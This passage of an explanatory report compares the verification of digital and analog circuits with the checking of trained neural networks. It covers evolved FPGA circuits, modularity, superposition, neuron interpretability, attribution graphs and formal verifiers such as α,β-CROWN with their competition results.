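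Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. One of them had an output that no neighbouring cell used, yet holding that output constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected an influence through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The ablation nearly went wrong because several cells in one corner each had an effect too small for the program to detect. It held them constant one after another, and their combined effect became noticeable. Thompson had to finish this part by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes to catch occasional spikes. The same thing could happen in a neural network, where a behaviour may depend on many small contributions that each look unnecessary.

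The circuit evolved at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature its output was steady at 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin for the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output sometimes dropped to 0 during the 10 kHz tone. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the output sometimes jumped to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent, and another 100 generations of evolution restored it.

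Later experiments on a different make of FPGA found an even stronger dependence on the individual chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator and loaded it into three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. They also designed an oscillator by hand, a simple ring of gates without a clock, and it ran at 9.4 to 9.9 megahertz on all four chips they tried. The lack of a clock alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) later repeated the tone experiment on modern hardware.

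In another case, Thompson's colleague Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, but the resulting circuit acted as a radio. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), it produced the required frequency by passing the hum of a nearby computer to the oscilloscope.

### What the later analysis could establish

Thompson and Layzell later analyzed the tone circuit in more detail. They found that it measures the length of each high pulse in the input, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, every loop in the circuit settles into a fixed state. Nothing they could measure changes until the pulse ends, yet the output then takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds, so something in the chip must time the pulse while all the gates are still.

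They never found out what it was, but they ruled out several explanations, including stray pulses circulating too fast to see, metastability, and the chip warming itself. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. A simulation of the circuit didn't reproduce the behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

Thompson and Layzell made more progress on the cells with no wired path to the output. These cells sit on or next to the routes of signals whose delays are critical, and changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The researchers could also explain how the rest of the circuit turns the small difference left by a pulse into a steady output.

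Their most useful result was that the circuit is very unlikely to start misbehaving after running correctly for a long time, which they could show without solving the mystery. Every high pulse forces all the loops into the same logic state, a kind of restoration that stops errors from building up over many cycles. They could show this because the gates behave as logic gates while the input is high, so ordinary digital reasoning applies.

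### What the score left out

The search didn't follow the design rules, which the score didn't reward. Thompson points out that human designers have to restrict how parts interact because they would otherwise have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. A genetic algorithm only has to test each circuit it produces. Thompson (1999) adds in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits.

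One experiment can't show that such searches always produce tangled designs. The encoding didn't favour modules, so Thompson found their absence unsurprising. Changing the test conditions can also change the result. Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* describes how Thompson continued the evolution on five FPGAs held at the limits of conditions such as temperature and supply voltage. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. But wider testing doesn't always help. When two other researchers, Miller and Thomson, evolved a three-bit multiplier using only part of its truth table, the search never found a generally correct multiplier, even when they drew new test cases at random in every generation.

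A trained network is easier to check than Thompson's circuit. Its weights define the computation, and the digital chip that runs it shields that computation from stray capacitance and temperature, so a copy on another machine behaves almost identically. A simple layered network also automatically meets two of the five conditions for separate checking, no loading and one-way signals. Training on outputs alone doesn't reward restoration or one function per part. The weights specify every connection, so the interfaces are all declared, but this helps little when each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

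### Simulations in which modules evolved

Searches can produce modules when something other than performance on a fixed task favours them. In simulations that Kashtan and Alon published in 2005, networks became modular when the goal kept changing and each new goal combined the same subproblems in a different way, but not when the goal stayed fixed. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues got the same effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

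*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. The networks received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether the left and right halves each contained an "object", meaning one of certain patterns. One set of 50 runs selected networks for performance alone. Another also favoured shorter total wiring, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

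They measured modularity with a number called *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random. The median *Q* was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. In 56 percent of the runs with the cost, dividing the network into its two most separate modules separated the left inputs from the right inputs. This never happened in the runs without the cost. The cost also improved performance. The median network got every answer right with it and 98 percent right without it. When the goal changed to finding an object in *either* half, networks evolved with the cost typically adapted in 3 generations and the others in 65.

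Clune and colleagues also searched directly for good networks at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, both modular and non-modular, so selection for performance alone does not favor the modular ones. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also led to modules nested inside larger ones.

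These results are encouraging for training checkable networks, but the networks had at most 129 adjustable numbers and the task divided neatly in two. A high *Q* also doesn't prove that the modules do separate jobs, because the cost raised *Q* even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels together. Changing goals don't always increase modularity. In the gene-network simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target alternated but modularity didn't increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target genes were involved.

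### Five predictions for trained networks

If the comparison with circuits is a good guide, the following should hold for neural networks trained in the ordinary way.

1. Proofs about whole networks become expensive quickly as the networks grow. In a network whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero, each neuron is either on or off, and once you know which are on, the whole network is a linear function. But if 60 neurons could be either on or off over the inputs in question, there are up to 2<sup>60</sup> cases, about a billion billion. Engineers often avoid a similar explosion in digital circuits by using the circuit's structure, but an ordinary network may not have enough structure for that.

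2. Equivalence checking works when one network comes from another through small changes, such as rounding the weights, and fails between networks trained separately. Related networks should have many internal quantities nearly in common, which can serve as cut points. Separately trained ones may have few or none, like differently built multipliers. Even related networks will rarely match exactly, so the rule for splitting a proof has to allow for errors:

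   |*f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) − *g*<sub>2</sub>(*g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*))| ≤ *L*δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>.

Here δ<sub>1</sub> is the largest difference before the cut, δ<sub>2</sub> is the largest difference that the second part adds, and *L* is the largest factor by which *f*<sub>2</sub> can magnify a difference in its input. If each of ten layers adds an error of 0.001 and can double the earlier error, the bound at the end is about 1.02, whereas logic gates would have removed the error at every stage.

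3. Knowing a network's internal structure shortens proofs only where the leftover interactions are small. Suppose someone explains a network in terms of 1,000 features, and each feature can disturb any other by up to 0.001. If the disturbances are random, they typically add up to about 0.03 and the explanation looks excellent. A proof has to allow for all 999 pushing the same way, which gives a total of about 1. To do better, it has to examine how the disturbances combine, and that is the work the explanation was supposed to save. Thompson's corner cells had the same property of being negligible one at a time but not together.

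4. Constraints on structure during training make networks easier to check, but at a price. Standard cells take up more area than hand-optimised circuits, and networks that can't share neurons between features should need more neurons or perform worse. The simulations with a connection cost are evidence against this, because the modular networks performed better. Clune and colleagues suggest that they had fewer parameters to optimise. They also note the common view that the best possible tangled design usually beats the best modular one, so the price may appear only when the search is good enough to find the best tangled designs.

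5. Without such constraints, people continue to check networks much as they check analog circuits. They test under many conditions, rely on experts to interpret the failures, repair the network and test again. Random tests can miss rare failures, and they are even weaker evidence about inputs that someone has chosen in order to cause a failure.

### The rival prediction

Lim's work on linear intent suggests the opposite. If a network's output is close to linear in the right variables, relatively few tests may describe it well, even though nobody can prove much about it. If 10,000 features each add a fixed amount to the output, 10,001 well-chosen tests would be enough to describe it.

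Thompson's circuit gives this view some support. Its internal waveforms were bizarre and its timing mechanism remains unknown, but its average output follows a simple curve, falling gradually from high for short input cycles to low for long ones. Temperature shifts the curve sideways. An engineer could predict the circuit's response to a new frequency fairly well from a handful of measurements, but not how it would behave if moved to another part of the chip, unless they had also treated location as an input.

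An analog designer usually knows which variable should behave linearly, because the circuit was designed that way. Nobody chooses those variables for a trained network, so researchers have to find them, and a linear function that fits ordinary inputs may still fail on rare ones. Researchers could test the rival prediction by fitting a simple function to a few experiments on a network's features, then checking whether it predicts the output when many features change at once. If it usually does, checking networks could still remain like analog practice, but it would take much less work than the number of possible inputs suggests.

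## Whether trained neural networks divide into separable parts

A simple function fitted to a few experiments on a network's features will predict the results of the others only if the features mostly don't affect one another. This depends mostly on the three conditions for checking parts separately that a layered design doesn't automatically satisfy: restoration, one function per part, and interaction only at declared interfaces.

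### Loading, direction and restoration

In loading and signal direction, neural networks are closer to digital circuits than to analog ones. If a network's last ten layers were deleted, the remaining layers would still compute the same numbers, whereas removing the second of the two voltage dividers changes the first one's output.

A language model feeds each word it produces back in as input, but only after a complete pass through the layers, much as a register passes on its value only at a clock tick. Training also sends information backwards, adjusting early layers to suit later ones. The layers' weights therefore depend on one another, like two analog blocks that a designer sized together, but signals still run one way when the network is in use.

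The chip that runs a network restores the bits that encode each activation, but it doesn't correct errors in the activation's value. Suppose an activation should be 0.50 but comes out as 0.47 because other features interfere with it. The chip's noise margins protect the bits that encode 0.47, but they can't change the value back to 0.50, because 0.47 is also a valid number. Likewise, a proof that the chip multiplies correctly doesn't show that the learned function is right or that it divides into separable parts.

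The learned function has some restoration of its own. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes a disturbance if its input stays below zero, but passes it on in full if the input is positive. Its response is therefore flat at only one end, unlike a logic gate's, which is flat at both. Choosing a word is a stronger kind of restoration. If a model always prints its most likely next word, a drop in that word's probability from 0.90 to 0.87 doesn't change the text. But nothing comparable happens between the layers, and later passes can still use the uncorrected activations from earlier words.

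### Superposition

Superposition breaks the condition that each part has one function. A small example has three features and only two neurons to store them. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.87), *c* = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores several features at once by adding their vectors. A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each number in the summed vector by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, then adding the results.

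| Features present | Measured *a* | Measured *b* | Measured *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| *a* and *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only *a* is present, replacing negative numbers with zero gives exactly the right answer. With *a* and *b* together, each appears at half strength. With all three, the vectors cancel, so the network represents the input the same way as one with no features.

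This still works well if the features are rare. Suppose each is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Then only about 1 percent of the inputs that have any of the features have more than one, so the network stores three features in the space of two and seldom makes a mistake. Training favors this arrangement, much as a car designer benefits from having one casting hold the gears and contain the oil. A guarantee for every input, however, has to cover the case where all three vanish.

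In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the example, so a larger network with that many dimensions can store many more than 1,000 features with slight interference between each pair.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Between them are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which contain the neurons. Each layer takes the stream as its input and adds its own output *o* to it, so after *n* layers the stream is

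*x*<sub>*n*</sub> = *x*<sub>0</sub> + *o*<sub>1</sub> + *o*<sub>2</sub> + … + *o*<sub>*n*</sub>.

The first layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its opposite. Any component can therefore affect any later one without going through the layers in between.

An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. If an earlier neuron adds the vector *w* and a later neuron has input weights *r*, the direct connection between them has strength *r* · *w*, which researchers call a virtual weight. In a model with 64 layers of 25,000 neurons each, a first-layer neuron has virtual weights to about 1.6 million later neurons, while a logic gate usually drives only a few other gates.

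Chips have shared connections too, but a controller lets only one unit use them at a time, and property checking can prove this. The components of a transformer all add to the residual stream without taking turns. The weights specify all of these interactions, but knowing them helps even less with finding separable parts than it does in a simple layered network, where a neuron connects only to the next layer.

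Finding better features doesn't remove this problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that even perfect features would have to pass through a stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. Their directions can't all be at right angles, so unrelated features still get virtual weights between them. The paper calls these interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Such a connection has no effect on ordinary text, but an unusual input might activate both features.

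Transformers also have a mild form of loading. Before each layer, they roughly divide the stream by its length. If one component contributes a vector of length 3, and all the others add up to a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, the total length is 5 and the component's contribution shrinks to 0.6. If the others' total doubles to 8, it shrinks to 0.35. The component's output is the same in both cases, but later layers receive a weaker version of it when the others add more.

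### Clusters and masks in small networks

Training could still produce separate parts by setting most of the unwanted interactions close to zero. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for such parts using only the weights. They treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link whose strength was the weight's absolute value, then used an algorithm to group the points into clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result.

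In one test, researchers trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and removed 90 percent of the connections during training. All ten divided into clusters better than any of 320 shuffled copies. The structure was therefore real but weak. With ten clusters, about 71 percent of the connection strength ran between clusters, compared with 74 percent in the shuffled copies. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, lowered the figure to 67 percent. Larger image classifiers also divided into clusters better than nearly all their shuffled copies.

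Weak links between two clusters don't show that the clusters do different jobs. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead looked for the weights that a given task needs. They froze a trained network's weights and searched for the smallest set that could still perform the task. They then removed exactly those weights to see what else depended on them.

One of their networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers, with different inputs and outputs for each pair. Using only the weights in the mask for the first pair, the network got every sum right for that pair and 1 percent right for the second. Without those weights, accuracy fell to 20 percent on the first pair but was still 94 percent on the second. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy without those weights was 2 percent on the first pair and 100 percent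 on the second.

The separation is good, but the network had learned addition twice. A digital designer would use the same adder design for both pairs and verify it once. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to use different weights for different functions, but don't reuse weights when the same function is needed again. This makes a counterpart to the standard cell less likely, because someone who had checked the first adder would still have to check the second.

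### Modularity in language models

Recent work has found clearer divisions in much larger networks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated how much each neuron's change between the two problems contributed to the change in the answer, and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons.

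The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 percent on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. To test whether these neurons affected accuracy, Han and colleagues replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 percent on tasks in different domains. Replacing the activations of language neurons had the most specific effect, lowering accuracy outside their domain by less than 0.5 percent.

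This is strong evidence of specialisation and counts against the idea that training on outputs alone always produces a tangled network, but it is weaker evidence of separation. Two random sets of that size would share at most about 0.1 percent of their neurons, and even tasks in different domains share at least 30 times as many. The experiment also covers only the most important neurons for each task, while a proof would have to cover the other 99.9 percent too.

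The divisions don't always follow the labels people would choose. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) measured how active each neuron was on different kinds of text in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Across four groups of academic subjects, none of 939,008 neurons had more than 60 percent of its activity in a single group. Across English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1 percent did.

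In the largest of the three models, switching off the 2 percent of neurons most specific to Chinese made the probability of the correct next token in Chinese text about 5,000 times lower on average than switching off random neurons did. In English text, the difference was about 1 percent. However, switching off the code neurons also lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons. Someone who removed the "code" neurons because the model didn't need to write programs would also have made it worse at math, which the label "code" doesn't indicate.

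Armstrong and colleagues suggest that separate parts form only where the training text is separate, as Chinese and English are. The results from the larger models make this doubtful as a general rule, because the three kinds of reasoning in those tests all used English text. The methods also differ. A neuron can be equally active on physics and history questions but affect the answer only in physics, and a measure of average activity would miss that difference. In both studies, code and mathematics share neurons.

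A network may also have separable parts that don't correspond to sets of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 simple tasks, then tried to divide each network into separate parts for two tasks that had nothing in common. They scored each division by whether removing one part harmed only the first task and removing the other harmed only the second. In networks whose neurons level off at both ends of their range, the best division by neurons scored between 0.00 and 0.08. Rotating the activations, so that each part was a set of directions across all the neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and allowing directions that weren't at right angles raised it to 0.47.

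Changing the variables helps here, as it does when an engineer describes an oscillator by its phase. But Saha and colleagues had to choose two tasks and then search for directions that separated them. They put the rest of the network's activity into a third group, which they didn't analyse. So the method can find a separation someone already suspects, but it doesn't produce a list of the network's parts.

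The number of parts can also depend on the researcher's choice. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a smaller model into a requested number of modules. One module covers programming when there are 10, but with 20, programming is split into narrower modules, such as code analysis and debugging.

### The dispute over neurons

For several years, many interpretability researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found an apparent example of superposition in an image classifier. A well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express the activations as a few active features from a very long list.

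Cammarata now argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the evidence. He and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of these half-neurons have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

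His best evidence against superposition comes from the image classifier. People could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the network had mixed unrelated concepts because it lacked room, retraining it at the same size shouldn't have helped. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixtures of unrelated concepts.

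Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to have several jobs have one job that grew. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The estimate therefore depends on what counts as one job and, as Cammarata acknowledges, on how many weak activations are included. Other researchers are less convinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings.

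A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on a model that uses only some of its groups of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those groups to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate it, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have multiple unrelated jobs.

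The figure of 92.2 percent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold, so anyone tracing how it chose a token has far more neurons to examine.

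*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic Fellows Program) examines what neurons add to the stream rather than what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron responds to two unrelated subjects but adds the same concept for both. Its inputs still matter for checking parts separately, because switching the neuron off to remove the fact about the program might also weaken the fact about the Gospel.

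Some of the disagreement disappears if superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, as Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors reasons that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A network could correct the errors with something like restoration, but Linsefors thinks this probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If this is right, each neuron comes fairly close to having one function, and the remaining difficulty is in how the neurons are connected.

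### Attribution graphs and parameter decomposition

Researchers tracing those connections have mostly worked with features instead of neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained up to 10 million features to replace the MLPs in an 18-layer model. They drew attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on a particular prompt. For a prompt asking for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three main paths ran from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output "DAG".

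The replacement is far from an equivalent netlist. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts that the original model got right without being very confident, and it gave the same next token as the original on only half of them. Small errors compounded across the layers, as they do where nothing restores the signal. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The graph is then exact for that prompt but may be wrong for another, much as SPICE's straight-line approximation of a transistor is accurate only near the point where SPICE calculated it.

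The graphs are also large. Removing the less important features typically leaves a tenth of them, and the smaller graph explains 20 percent less of the behaviour, but it can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain the attention patterns themselves. An attribution graph still records only what happened on one input, so it is more like a trace from a simulation than a circuit diagram.

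Neurons may give simpler graphs than researchers expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Using the original neurons also avoids the errors that replacing them introduces.

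Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. It writes a table of weights as a sum of simple pieces,

*W* = *P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + … + *P*<sub>*k*</sub>,

and searches for pieces of which only a few are needed on any one input. Because the pieces add up to the original weights, this describes the network itself. Linsefors notes that one such decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons, which would be surprising if each neuron were storing several functions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam describes MLPs as fairly sparse already and expects parameter decomposition to be more useful for attention, which has no neurons to examine. But a piece that is unnecessary on every tested input may still matter on another.

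Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This work resembles how engineers test and repair analog circuits.

### Why one job per neuron would not give isolation

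Even if every neuron had exactly one job and researchers had described each one correctly, the descriptions would not show which neurons could be checked separately. A logic gate's description is useful because the gate also removes small errors and affects only the gates wired to its output. A neuron with one job would still add its vector, and any interference the vector causes, to a stream that every later layer uses.

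A single behaviour can also depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. Each neuron can be interpreted on its own, but the fact depends on the sum of their effects. Similarly, removing 92.2 percent of the weak activations did little harm on average, but together they could still have a large effect on a particular input.

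*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an example of parts that work separately but not together. Researchers can often steer a language model towards a behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model towards a different task. When he added both, the model did a third, unrelated task. He also found a single vector that produced four different tasks at four different strengths. If a feature were just a direction, changing the vector's strength should only make the feature stronger or weaker.

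This counts against the prediction, at least as a general rule, that a few tests of a network's features would describe it well. Hewitt trained these vectors to have this effect, so they don't show how often features combine unexpectedly, and he agrees that adding vectors often works well in practice. But no choice of components can produce such a result in a digital circuit without loops, because the components' truth tables determine what the combination does.

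## Proving properties of a whole network

A network's weights determine its output for every input, just as the truth tables of a circuit's gates do. A program can therefore try to prove something about a whole network without knowing what any neuron represents. This is the counterpart of property checking, and the statement to prove usually has the form

for every input *x* in a region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies a condition *P*.

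For an image classifier, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a cat by at most 1/255 in each colour value, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *P* might be that "cat" scores higher than every other label. Researchers call this property local robustness. A small picture has 3,072 colour values, and each can go down, stay the same or go up, so the proof covers about 10<sup>1465</sup> images. But it doesn't cover any other photograph. Nobody has a formal definition of what a cat looks like, so a labelled example has to take the place of a specification.

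### Bound propagation

The simplest method is bound propagation, in which a tool passes ranges of values through the layers to get a guaranteed range for the output. Suppose a network computes relu(*x*) + relu(−*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, where relu, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2. But the output could reach 2 only if *x* were both 1 and −1. The sum equals the absolute value of *x*, so its true range is 0 to 1.

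The output never exceeds 1.5, but these bounds don't prove it. False negatives at cut points have the same cause. The equivalence checker loses the information that the signals at the cut come from the same inputs. Both methods can raise false alarms, but neither can prove a property that is false.

The looseness can grow quickly with depth. Suppose one layer takes in *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and computes *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer computes half the sum and half the difference of these, it gets back *a* and *b*, but treating the two ranges as independent gives −2 to 2 for each. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed ranges are 1,024 times too wide, although the numbers are the same as at the start.

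Most current verifiers avoid much of this by keeping bounds as linear functions of the input instead of as plain numbers. For a neuron whose input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, they use

α*z* ≤ relu(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the neuron's response. In the first example this gives relu(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and relu(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When the tool adds the two, *x* cancels and leaves an upper bound of exactly 1. The ten pairs of layers also cause no loss, because the tool still has the formulas *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* and can cancel the terms.

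Linear bounds are still only approximate. Suppose two neurons both compute relu(*x*), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but its linear upper bound is (*x* + 1)/2 − α*x*, which gives 0.5 at the best choice, α = ½. By symmetry, the lower bound is −0.5.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the remaining error by considering cases. If *x* is positive, both of those neurons are on and the difference is *x* − *x* = 0. If *x* is negative, both are off and the difference is 0 − 0 = 0. In general, the method goes as follows:

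1. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Search for a counterexample, for instance by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that brings the output closest to breaking the condition.
3. If neither works, choose a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, and split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
4. Repeat from step 1 for each case, using the extra information to tighten the bounds.

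This method is called branch and bound. Neurons that are always on or always off within the region need no splitting, so a small region usually leaves few undecided neurons. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, but fixing one often decides several others, and the bounds may prove a case long before the verifier has fixed every neuron. A SAT solver saves work in much the same way, and the verifier NeuralSAT also uses the solvers' technique of learning a new clause from each contradiction.

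No such method can be fast on every network unless P equals NP. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, and proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. The reason is that a small ReLU network can imitate any 3-SAT formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that NOT *p* is 1 − *p*. For a clause (*p* OR *q* OR *r*), a neuron can compute

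1 − relu(1 − *p* − *q* − *r*),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 if at least one is true. Adding this up over *m* clauses gives *m* only if every clause holds. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so a second output adds up *p* − relu(2*p* − 1) over all the variables. This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output *m* and the second output 0 therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

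So finding a counterexample is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. The problem is also in NP, because the network is linear once we know which neurons are on, and a standard algorithm can then quickly check whether a counterexample fits that pattern. Proving that there is no counterexample is coNP-complete, so the worst case looks much the same for networks as for equivalence checking of circuits. Chips are easier in practice because the netlist comes from the RTL. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks contain anything as useful.

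### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The winning tool combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and automatically tunes the slopes α of the bounds.

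α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve other tools. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample within the time limit. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182.

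| Network | Parameters | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

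The ACAS Xu networks tell an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, and the properties to be verified cover large parts of the input space instead of the area around one example. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some problems took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

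The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property posed for VGG-16 but only 62 percent of those posed for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons' states fixed. A transformer's attention layers also multiply activations by one another, so the tool has to bound products of uncertain numbers, which is harder than bounding a ReLU. The transformers' developers had made them shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify, and they classify only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly.

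The choice of problems affects the percentages too. The transformer benchmark excluded every problem that simple linear bounds could prove. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six classifiers and ran out of time on 5 percent. The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many hard ones, and the same tool solved only 38.

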